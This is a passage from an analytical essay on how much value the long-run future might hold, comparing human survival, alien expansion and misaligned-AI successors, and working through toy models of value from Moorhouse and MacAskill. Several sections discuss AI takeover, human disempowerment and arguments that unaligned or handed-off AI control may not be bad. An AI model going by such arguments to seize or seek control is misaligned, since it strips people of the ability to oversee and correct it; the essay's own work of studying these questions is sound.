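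Yudkowsky can stop it by saying how much difference is too much. Two humans who disagree about the best kind of pleasure still both care about conscious experience, while a paperclip maximiser doesn't. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but if he draws it there, he has to give up the claim that small errors in general are fatal. He can still claim that a few large omissions are fatal, which is easier to believe and implies that far fewer futures are valueless.

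### One ruler or many

Carlsmith traces much of the trouble to the assumption that a single agent will control everything and push its values to the limit. People have always had different values, and they have mostly coped by preventing anyone from having that kind of power. Spreading power around isn't enough by itself, because a universe divided between agents that want staples and agents that want drawing pins may be no better than one full of paperclips. In his view, agents with good values need at least enough power to protect themselves, but they don't need all of it.

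Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about shares. Even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest, some groups might pursue it and others not, so the future could have anywhere from almost none to almost all of the possible value. Suppose any group in control has a 5 per cent chance of having the right values, groups with the wrong values produce nothing good or bad, and value is linear in resources. P is the probability that the future's value is not negligible, and K is its expected value in that case.

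| Who controls the resources | P | K | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5 per cent | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 equal groups, each right or wrong independently | 99.4 per cent | about 0.05 | 0.05 |

The expected value is the same in both rows, because on average 5 per cent of the resources are controlled by someone who would use them well. But with one ruler, 19 futures out of 20 are worthless, while with a hundred groups, hardly any futures are worthless and nearly all are mediocre. Two people with the same opinion of human values could therefore disagree about whether most futures are valueless just because they expect power to be divided differently.

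Division helps much less if each group's chance of getting its values right is as small as the strongest version of the fragility argument implies. If that chance is one in a million, a hundred groups have only about one chance in ten thousand that any of them gets it right. Division also helps less if the groups share a culture and so tend to make the same mistakes. And if the groups with the wrong values cause suffering instead of merely wasting resources, the 5 per cent may not be enough to outweigh it.

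## Could aliens or artificial minds fill the era with worthwhile lives instead?

If humanity dies out, aliens or machines that had replaced us might still use the stars we would have used. The value humanity adds to the era is therefore the value of its own future minus the value of whatever would otherwise use the same stars. Bostrom's estimate of lost lives leaves out the value of that alternative. So does the value scale, since its zero stands for extinction with nothing of moral worth to follow.

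Let h be the average value of a star used by our descendants, a its value if aliens use it, and m its value under an AI that has taken over from us. Let q be the chance that aliens would reach the star if nobody from Earth did. Then:

loss from extinction with no successor = h − q × a

loss from an AI takeover = h − m

Suppose that h is 1, a is 0.4, q is 0.5 and m is 0.1. An asteroid that killed everyone would reduce the value per star by 0.8. An AI takeover would reduce it by 0.9, because the AI would also keep the aliens out. If m were 0.9, the takeover would reduce it by only 0.1, though everyone now alive might die in it. Nobody knows a, m or q with any confidence.

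### Would anyone else take the stars?

The best-known estimate comes from Robin Hanson and three co-authors, in "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021). They start from a puzzle that Loeb and colleagues raised, which is that nearly all civilisations should arise much later than ours did if small stars suit life. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that early civilisations spread quickly and take the planets before later ones can arise, so any civilisation that arises at all has to do so early.

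Their model has three inputs. The first is n, the number of unlikely steps life must pass to produce a civilisation. The chance that life has passed them all by time t rises roughly as t^n, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6 = 64. Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. The second input is the overall rate at which expanding civilisations appear, which they set by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical date. The third is the speed of expansion. We see no such civilisations, so any that exist must expand at a large fraction of light speed, because we would probably have seen slower ones coming.

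With these inputs, expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. We would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so 30 million would be 0.15 per cent of them. Galaxy counts depend on how small a galaxy one includes, but if the model is roughly right, more than 99 per cent of the space within our reach will go to others whatever we do.

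It would also mean that our stars wouldn't stay empty for long if we went extinct. The neighbours would expand past the place where they would have met us and reach our stars a few billion years later than we would have, a short delay compared with the trillions of years that red dwarfs burn. So q would be close to 1, and the loss from extinction would be close to h − a.

The case for the model is weaker if red dwarfs are barren and life needs only one or two unlikely steps, because humanity then isn't surprisingly early and there is much less to explain. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord accounted for the uncertainty about how life and intelligence arise, and put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent. If we are alone, q is zero or close to it, and only machines from Earth could take our place.

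### Seven kinds of future

The most detailed attempt to say what a and m might be is by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, sort futures into seven classes and compare four scenarios:

- humans build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want;
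- humans never build one, and never greatly enhance their own intelligence either;
- a random alien species, which has solved its own version of the problem, arrives tomorrow and takes over everything within our reach;
- humans build a superintelligence that doesn't share their values.

As a reader complained in the comments, the first scenario is good almost by definition and the last is bad almost by definition, so the middle two are more informative. The second is artificial, since neither author believes humanity could avoid superintelligence for ever. Soares, who supplied these odds, gives four-to-one odds that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose their stars to aliens or to an alien-built machine. If they didn't, his odds for the classes of outcome are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0. These add up to 73, so the chance of the second class, for instance, is 50/73, or 68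 per cent.

| Class | What it takes | Humans keep their stars | All cases without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95 per cent of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | As good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | As good as filling it with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than empty space, with plenty of experience | 7% | 15% |
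| Unconscious Meh | No worse than empty space, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The last column combines three cases: a 20 per cent chance that humans keep control, a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens take over, and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned machine built by aliens takes over. Soares describes all the numbers as rough, unstable and off the cuff.

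The blend also gives some idea of what he expects from aliens. If we remove the human part and treat every misaligned machine as Unconscious Meh, about 40 per cent of what remains is Pretty Good, a little over a quarter is Conscious Meh, a fifth is Unconscious Meh and about 5 per cent is Weak Dystopia. Each figure could be off by several points because the published odds are rounded.

The class called Pretty Good doesn't require anyone to be conscious, so an outcome in that class may not fill the era with worthwhile lives. Soares thinks the most common kind of advanced alien probably has an intricate and fascinating culture but no experience at all. He suspects that people might, on reflection, value such a culture anyway, but a hedonist would put its galaxies in the same class as empty ones.

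His comparisons between scenarios imply larger losses than the percentages suggest. He expects giving up superintelligence to make the future orders of magnitude worse, and suspects, without much confidence, that alien rule would be orders of magnitude worse still. If each step divides the value by 100, the alien future is worth a ten-thousandth of the best one. That is far enough below the cutoff to count as negligible, though such a future could still contain a vast number of happy lives.

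Soares ranks misaligned AI lowest, and he hasn't softened his view since. His 2025 book with Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

### Why aliens might do better than machines

Soares and Bensinger expect aliens to use the stars better than a misaligned machine would, mainly because evolution would have shaped the aliens' values through processes similar to those that shaped ours, making overlap more likely. A small genome has to build a whole brain, many species must cooperate to survive, and selection favours creatures whose descendants last. Human kindness towards strangers may have begun as an accident of evolution. Our ancestors depended on people outside the family, couldn't work out the exact payoff of each favour, and advanced too fast for selection to reduce this generosity. Other species may have had similar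 accidents. AI training selects for whatever makes the system capable soonest, so there is much less reason to expect anything similar from it.

An alien that cares about conscious experience, as humans do, could create a great deal of joy or, if it is a sadist, a great deal of suffering. A machine indifferent to experience is unlikely to try to create either. Soares guesses that aliens' overlap with human values helps on balance.

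He also thinks a machine is less likely than an alien to be conscious at all. In his view, the feeling of being someone is a fairly accidental product of human evolution, and a being could understand physics, plan and build without it.

The essay describes a machine that takes a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and if it hasn't, resets time and tries again. The machine never thinks, but the history it finally lets stand would contain factories, spacecraft and strong defences, because a universe full of paperclips requires them. An observer would be convinced that someone had planned it all. So steering the world towards a complicated goal doesn't logically require experience.

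Soares also distrusts the sympathy people feel for anything that behaves like a person. Suppose that after every sneeze, people silently told themselves "I sneezed", and that this inner remark was what mattered morally. Dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons we do, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also make the remark, because whatever causes the sneeze needn't cause the remark.

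Soares gives odds of one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species are conscious, and a further one-in-four chance that his whole picture contains some huge mistake. He is much more pessimistic about machines, and thinks it about 90 per cent likely that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1 per cent of them would be conscious.

The time machine example shows only that powerful steering without experience is possible in principle. Nobody can build a time machine, and it works by having unlimited attempts, whereas any real mind has to model the world, learn and choose with limited resources. The two sides disagree about whether a system can do all that without experience. Soares also says that he has only fragments of a theory of consciousness, and he doesn't set them out, so a reader can check that his position is coherent but not that his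 odds are sensible.

One comment on the essay suggests that even an alien species without feelings might host worthwhile lives as part of a trade. Suppose our descendants meet a species that wants matter in a certain microscopic shape and doesn't care how its computers think. Our descendants could give their own computers that shape, and in return the aliens could run their computations in a way that produced joy. If each side gave up almost nothing by making the change, both would gain enormously. The trade only works if both sides are strong enough to demand something, so it couldn't help humanity if we had already lost to an AI we built.

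### Successors worth having

In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction counts as zero, the gamble is worth nine-tenths as much as the aligned AI, so a good successor must be worth at least that much.

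Christiano's guess for a typical unaligned AI was much lower. He thought its own flourishing might make up for a quarter of the value lost by building it, but that more thought could move his figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

He distinguishes whether an AI's own life matters from whether it wants good things. An AI could suffer and deserve kindness, and still be a terrible choice to run the universe. For the long-run future, he cares mostly about what the AI wants, because it will shape far more matter than it is made of. If its goals are worthless, he doubts that valuable lives would appear as a by-product in significant numbers, since nobody would be trying to create them.

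He says people who expect to like whatever comes after us usually think of AIs as children, but that it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. His example is an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space, maximising a goal distantly derived from profit. Engineers will also be able to make machines seem lovable, and he worries that the automated PepsiCo could look like a victim and anyone who objected to it like a monster.

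But he does think some unaligned minds would be good successors. In his example, we evolve a civilisation inside a computer simulation and, shortly before it reaches our level, show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect trade places, which seems much better than each taking a 10 per cent risk of extinction. To avoid giving the universe to brutes, we would test the simulated people first and release them only if they would do the same for others. Even someone who doesn't care about strangers has a reason to take part, because we might be in such a simulation ourselves, being tested.

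Readers objected that the test would require us to predict the behaviour of alien minds beyond anything we had observed, which might be as hard as aligning an AI. The simulated people's decision would depend on simulations of their own, and we couldn't run those in full without enormous computers. Christiano replied that if we could rerun evolution, we could put the simulated people in a huge range of situations and ask some of them to explain the rest.

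If the argument works, it applies to minds that arose roughly as ours did, not to a system trained to perform tasks. Christiano would hand control even to a promising successor only as a fallback. People who build an aligned AI can think for longer and still hand over control later.

### Would our descendants do any better?

Matthew Barnett has since argued more boldly, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, that on the total view it may hardly matter whether humans with obedient machines or machines with their own aims control the future. He points out that an AI takeover would leave behind an AI civilisation, not an empty universe.

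He starts with consciousness. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in two such different brains, it can't be very rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than by what it is made of. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, and an advanced AI might easily work like that.

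The octopus is better evidence about aliens than about machines, because octopuses and humans are both animals that evolved to find food and avoid being eaten. Barnett replies that an AI trained to act in a complicated physical world would face some of the same pressures. That is plausible for a robot that has to look after itself, but less so for a program that proves theorems.

Barnett argues that today's AI systems learn from human writing, so their aims will probably resemble ours more than a paperclip maximiser's. He accepts that a system could learn human concepts without sharing human preferences. But even an odd aim wouldn't make a machine's life worthless. A conscious machine might get as much satisfaction from paperclips as people get from luxury watches.

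Most of his argument is about humans, who he thinks would do less good with the stars than Bostrom's readers suppose. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, hardly anyone is eager to add happy beings to the universe, and most of the creatures people do create are farm animals. Rich descendants would mainly spend their resources on themselves and their families. How many conscious machines they made would then depend on whether those machines worked more cheaply than other kinds, as it would in a civilisation run by AIs.

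The argument is strongest if good lives come mostly as a by-product of economic activity. One of Barnett's critics expects most future beings to exist because somebody wanted them to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resources spent on purpose to create good lives yield a thousand times as much value as the same resources spent on anything else. A human civilisation that devotes 1 per cent of its resources to this gets

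0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 11

for each unit of resources, while an AI civilisation that devotes nothing to it gets 1. If the AIs devoted half of 1 per cent, they would get about 6. So a small minority of altruists could decide which civilisation was better, and Barnett's observation that most people aren't utilitarians doesn't settle it. He needs the AIs to contain about as many altruists as we do. Training on human writing might give them some, but nobody has shown that it gives them as many.

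The same critic estimates that misaligned AI would be much better than leaving distant galaxies unused for ever, but somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth at all, because aliens might have used the galaxies better. In the notation above, m is between 0 and q × a.

Another reply is that keeping humans in control preserves option value. If AIs turn out to deserve the universe, people who have kept control can still give it to them, but nobody could take it back from an AI that had seized it. Barnett answers that this assumes something special about human values. His objection is sound if our descendants would never consider whether to hand over the universe, because the option has no value if nobody will use it.

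Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, shares Barnett's low expectations of human rule but draws a different conclusion. The pseudonymous essay compares three worlds: one run on the correct moral view, one run on a fair compromise among reasonable views, and one that drifts as ours does. It guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so a drifting world achieves less than 1 per cent of the possible value. The essay argues that wise machines could do much better and that people should eventually let them make most of the important decisions. But the machines must first be shown to be aligned, consistent, good at philosophy, willing to change their minds and reliable in smaller matters. Under this proposal, artificial minds would fill the era with good lives because humans had chosen them carefully, so it gives no reason to expect the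 same from machines that took power without passing those tests.

### If humanity survives with a sliver

AIs could take over without killing anyone. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov thinks AIs may well keep nearly all of the reachable universe and permanently leave humanity with a tiny part of it.

He argues that AIs with fully developed technology would need only matter and energy, and that a comfortable home for humanity would take a minute fraction of those. Even a slight concern for us would therefore be enough for them to preserve us, just as most people would want to preserve a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. AIs might acquire that much concern by learning from human writing. They would also lack a factory farmer's reason to treat us badly, because superintelligent machines would want nothing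 from us.

Sceptics in the comments doubt that AIs would spare us just because they would give up little by doing so. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about one part in two billion of the Sun's light by sparing the Earth, the same fraction that a person with 200 billion dollars loses by giving away 100. Yet most of us don't receive 100 dollars from each such person. Another commenter thinks the balance is too delicate, because we would be extinct if the AIs valued us slightly less and would have a real share of power if they valued us slightly more. Nesov replies that humanity as a whole is much harder for an AI to overlook than any one person is for a billionaire. He concedes that a stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from stored records, which would preserve the species' future but not help us.

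Even if humanity kept only the Solar System, the Sun's light could support about 2 × 10^27 lives at the generous energy allowance used earlier, some 10^16 times as many as have been lived so far. Nesov sees no reason for those lives to be less than excellent. But none of those people's minds could grow as large as the largest AIs, and once the stars had gone, a small store of fuel would run out sooner than a large one.

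The Solar System alone is almost nothing as a share of what was possible. Nesov counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies, a more cautious figure than Ord's. With 10^11 stars in each, one star is about 2.5 × 10^−21 of the total. On a linear view, humanity would need 4 million galaxies to reach a thousandth of the best feasible future. If Hanson and his co-authors are right, a human civilisation might never have held more than 100,000 galaxies, so a single galaxy would be a hundred-thousandth of the best, which is still negligible. But on a bounded view with a low ceiling, the Solar System alone could be worth 0.8, like common-sense utopia, and most of its inhabitants would probably agree with that valuation.

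Those scores count only the human part of the future. The whole future could still be close to the best possible, however small the human part, if the AIs filled the other galaxies with happy minds. But if they filled those galaxies with suffering, even a perfect society around one star could not make up for it.

Nesov thinks giving the galaxies away would be a very bad trade when humanity could wait. By Ord's figures, delaying superintelligence for a thousand years, until people knew how to build it safely, would lose humanity a few thousand of 20 billion galaxies. Most people now alive would also miss whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them, perhaps including much longer lives. He suspects this loss is the only serious argument left for hurrying.

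## How far short of the best is a surviving civilisation likely to fall?

Even if humanity avoids extinction, keeps control of its machines and reaches the stars before anyone else, it could still end up far below the best feasible future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it probably would, unless people deliberately aimed for the best. They use "eutopia" for any future worth more than 0.9 on the value scale, and compare reaching one to sailing to an uninhabited island. Sailors are more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, or if they can send several boats.

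The essay is about what share of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly-great (worth more than 0.5) if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A moral view is "fussy" if it implies that this share is very small, say under 1 per cent, and "easygoing" if it implies that mostly-great futures are common.

### What could be wrong with common-sense utopia?

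Many people would call common-sense utopia at least mostly-great, because its hundred billion people are happy, rich, safe and free to live as they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view easygoing liberalism, and reply that a society can have a terrible flaw that few of its members notice. For most of history people lived with slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't think these were wrong. Today tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

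An easygoing liberal can reply that wealth and technology will fix such flaws, and common-sense utopia by definition contains very little animal suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for mistakes that could persist in a world where everyone gets most of what they want.

| Decision | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How far to spread | People stay near the Sun, and on the total view nearly all possible good lives go unlived | People settle everywhere, and on some environmentalist views they ruin what should have been a nature reserve |
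| Digital minds | Humans own them like software, and their lives are far worse than they could have been | They get the vote, outnumber humans and run society, which is a disaster if human values have special importance |
| Wellbeing | Blissful minds with no knowledge or friendship fill space, and the objective list theory is right | People live rich and varied lives, and hedonism is right |
| Who gets the stars | Whoever arrives first keeps them, so a few people control almost everything | Everyone gets an equal share, and many waste theirs or use it to do harm |
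| Variety | Everyone lives a copy of one ideal life, and diversity matters | Lives are diverse but mostly far from ideal, and diversity doesn't matter |

None of these rows has a cautious choice, because each option would be a grave mistake on some serious moral view. That isn't evidence that any particular option is a mistake. Someone confident in hedonism, for example, can ignore half of the third row. The table is more worrying for people who are unsure which views are right, or who doubt that future decision-makers will share theirs.

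Impatience is another possible flaw, and a small amount of it can do a lot of damage. Suppose that from 2100 people value each year 2 per cent less than the one before. They would then accept a gain of one unit next year in exchange for losing half a unit every year for a million years, starting in 2270. If all years count equally, that trade gains one unit and loses about 500,000. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version, the losses start in 2250, which is about ten years too early for even people this impatient to accept the trade.

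Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that common-sense utopia looks nearly ideal, even though much could be wrong with it, because we make the same mistake about whole societies that we make about our own lives. People often expect that one change, such as a better job, would make their lives almost perfect, and after getting it they notice everything that is still missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the comparison could mislead, because people might lose most of what was possible and never feel discontented. For example, hardly anyone today misses the extra people who would exist if society were larger.

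### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of its good features rather than their average, so one failure could remove most of it. A world of happy, free clones might fall far short because it lacks variety, and a world of diverse, happy drones might fall far short because they were engineered for their work. In one example, six features score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

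Their toy model has five features, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and each independent of the others:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each feature has a mean of 1/2, and the mean of a product of independent features is the product of their means, so the mean value is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 0.03. The essay treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future here, although it defines it elsewhere as the 99.99th. The last column of the table converts the results to the value scale using the 99.99th percentile.

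| Future | Value in the model | Score on the value scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1 |

On this model, a few excellent futures raise the mean almost to the 75th percentile, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures are mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point to human lives as an example of the same pattern. Someone with good friends and plenty of money might have an excellent life if not for severe depression, but their wellbeing may be closer to the average person's than to what it would be without the depression. This supports the idea that one flaw can do disproportionate damage, but not that a life's value is found by multiplying the values of its features, so that one near zero makes the rest nearly worthless. Many people with severe chronic pain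 still find a great deal in their lives worth having.

### What the model assumes

As with the ten features considered earlier, the mean depends heavily on whether the features are independent. At the opposite extreme, all five always have the same score x, so the value is x^5 and the mean is 1/6. The range of scores matters too, since a rich and free civilisation might never score below a half on any feature.

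| Assumption about the five features | Mean score | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each between 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 per cent |
| Always equal, between 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 13 per cent |
| Independent, each between 0.5 and 1 | 0.29 | 8 per cent |

Mostly-great futures are uncommon in all three versions, but the mean changes nearly sixfold between the first row and the last. The model therefore gives better support to the claim that few surviving civilisations will get more than half of what is possible than to any estimate of how much they will get.

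Nobody knows how many features the model should have either. With 66 of them, the mean value is about 10^−20, but the best feasible future also gets worse, so the mean on the value scale is still about 0.003. That figure depends on how finely someone divides up what matters. For example, "freedom" could count as one feature or three.

More seriously, no outcome in the model can be worse than extinction. A civilisation that spread suffering wildlife through space or mistreated trillions of digital minds would get a low positive score, when it should get a negative one. Letting the features go below zero doesn't fix this, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a world with two disasters would be scored as good.

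In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objected that the series assumes the future will be positive, when descendants very different from us might create a future with zero expected value. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or unworthy of attention. Leaving them out doesn't weaken the claim that mostly-great futures are rare, since including them would only make mostly-great futures rarer, but it does raise the average. A 5 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good would lower the average score from 0.05 to slightly below zero.

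### Views without a ceiling

The product model is only an illustration. Someone could reject it and still hold a fussy moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main ways value might depend on resources, looking for one that makes mostly-great futures common.

On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value to the total regardless of what happens elsewhere. The ideal plan is therefore to find the arrangement of matter that creates the most value per unit of resources and repeat it everywhere. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a simple experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. To come close to the best future, a civilisation needs to control most of the reachable resources and use them in nearly the best way. If it filled every galaxy with something less than half as efficient as the ideal, it would score below 0.5.

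Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the rest. The evidence about pleasure discussed earlier is mixed. Forethought reports that in informal polls people generally refused a gamble with equal chances of death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but fear of death could explain the refusals.

Most of that evidence bears on whether the best uses of resources are a *thousand* times better than the others, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion about linear views requires only a factor of two. If a typical good use were a third as efficient as the best one, the future would score about 0.33, which is too low to be mostly-great but far from negligible. Requiring such a small factor makes their conclusion hard to avoid, but it also makes it weaker than it sounds, because it implies only that most futures score below a half,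 not how far below.

They also argue that if we are merely unsure whether the best uses are vastly better than the rest, then in expectation the best uses are vastly better, which would put most futures much lower. Suppose there is an even chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one and an even chance that it is a thousand times as good. If a typical use is worth 1, the best is worth (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501 on average, and the typical use achieves only 0.2 per cent of that. But if the best use is worth 1, the typical use is worth either 0.5 or 0.001, which averages about 25 per cent of the best. Both calculations start from the same facts, so the answer depends on which value we hold fixed.

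Forethought's later paper gives a good reason to distrust the first method. Anyone who uses that method also has to consider that the best use might be a hundred thousand times better than the rest, or ten billion times. Unless the probabilities of these multiples fall as fast as the multiples rise, the more extreme possibilities will dominate the average, and it will have no finite value. We know too little to be confident that the probabilities fall that fast.

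On one linear view, near-best futures might be less rare. A utilitarian who thought infinite value was possible might try the most promising way of creating it first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that a civilisation would still have to pursue a very specific and unusual goal, so near-best futures would be just as rare.

### Ceilings on value

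Linear views have the strange implication that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A bounded view avoids this if its upper limit on value is low enough that common-sense utopia achieves most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still fussy, even though boundedness seems to suit an easygoing liberal.

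The ceiling might apply to the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can observe and so may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose they contribute a million times as much value as humanity ever could. Our whole contribution then covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. This view is therefore linear in practice, since half the resources would make half the difference, to within about one part in a million.

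Alternatively, the ceiling might apply only to the difference humanity makes. This makes the easygoing result easier to reach but leads to odd choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and our contribution can count for at most 5.

| | Rest is worth 0 | Rest is worth 10 | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | We add 4 | We add 4 | 4 or 14 |
| Option B | We add 15 | We subtract 5 | 15 or 5 |

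Option B is better for the universe, because it gives an even chance of 5 or 15, while option A gives an even chance of 4 or 14. But with our contribution capped at 5, option A averages 4 and option B averages (5 − 5)/2 = 0, so A is better on this view. To choose A, a person would have to care more about humanity's own record than about how things turn out overall.

Even someone who accepts this still has to decide how to count bad things. They could subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to the result (joint counting), or apply a limit to each and then subtract (separate counting). As an example, let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia around one star, and let x units of good or bad count for

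f(x) = x / (1 + x)

One unit then counts for 0.5, and no amount counts for more than 1. There are about 10^22 stars within reach.

| Future | Good | Bad | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every star used well | 10^22 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One star's worth of bad | 10^22 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten stars' worth of bad | 10^22 | 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
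| A million galaxies of each, plus one utopia | 10^17 + 1 | 10^17 | 0 | 0.5 |

With separate counting, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe would fall to the mostly-great threshold if it used one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad ends. Global wealth is about 400 trillion dollars, and the same fraction of it is four millionths of a cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate counting is extremely fussy, and it is fussier still if bad things count for more than good ones.

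Separate counting also has a consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw out. Suppose every common-sense utopia contains a little suffering, a millionth as much as its good. One such utopia scores about 0.5. With a thousand of them, the good counts for 0.999 and the bad for 0.001, so the total is 0.998. With 10^22 of them, the good and the bad are both at their limits, and the total is almost exactly zero. An excellent civilisation would become worthless by growing, though nothing got worse for anyone in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate counting, with no real limit on how much the bad can count, perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. If they are right, the other kinds must have serious problems too.

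Joint counting is the one easygoing view Moorhouse and MacAskill find. Its main problem is in the last row of the table, where a million galaxies of horror and a million galaxies of bliss cancel out, and adding one pleasant solar system makes the whole future mostly-great. That is hard to believe, but linear views imply that common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, which many people will find just as hard to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill have shown that each easygoing view has a serious problem, but not that the problems with fussy views are less serious.

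### A ceiling without a floor

Many people who accept a limit on how good the future could be would reject a limit on how bad it could be. Forethought describes a future called common-sense infernotopia, in which the resources of the Solar System support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain throughout their very long lives. Someone could use a machine that would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the machine is right only when the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10 per cent. If badness had a limit and this hell was already close to it, a small chance of escape could justify a near-certainty of ten times as many victims, which most people would reject.

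A low ceiling combined with no floor can make survival a bad bet. Suppose the best possible future counts for about as much as one common-sense utopia, or 1 unit. The worst would turn the resources of all 10^22 stars to creating suffering, and count for at least −10^22. If q is the probability of that future, the expected value of survival is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10^22

This is negative whenever q is above about 10^−22, roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. Nobody can claim to know that cosmic hell is less likely than that. So an easygoing view that treats almost any decent future as close to the best possible may imply that humanity should hope to die out.

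One objection to this argument is that extinction might not be better if aliens would then take our stars and were more likely than us to fill them with suffering. Another is that the argument depends on multiplying a minuscule probability by enormous stakes, and avoiding that kind of reasoning was one of the main motives for having a ceiling. Someone could ignore minuscule probabilities of both good and bad outcomes, but they would then have to give up expected value in such cases and would have less need of a ceiling. Ignoring minuscule probabilities also wouldn't help if the chance of cosmic hell were as high as one in a thousand.

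MacAskill doesn't accept the pessimistic conclusion himself. In unfinished work he estimates that suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness once we allow for moral uncertainty. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones.

### Which moral view should decide?

Most people aren't certain of any of these views and may be tempted to average the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three views and give each a probability of one third.

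| Future | No ceiling, no floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, which would make it mostly-great after all. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which the views themselves don't require. We could instead suppose that the two views without a floor agree about how bad the worst future is. Every score in the first column must then be multiplied by 10,000.

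The choice of method can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of leading to common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. Before the multiplication, the cautious plan averages 0.53 and the ambitious plan −333. After it, the averages are 167 and 1,667, so the ambitious plan scores higher.

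Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against the simple average with an example from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the gap between extinction and the best future is held fixed, this discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in any decision about a benefit of known size to less than a billionth of what it had been. It seems absurd that a moral view should matter less because there is more to gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, and these again favour fussy views. They draw this conclusion tentatively, which is about right given that no method of comparison is widely accepted.

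### Disappointing futures

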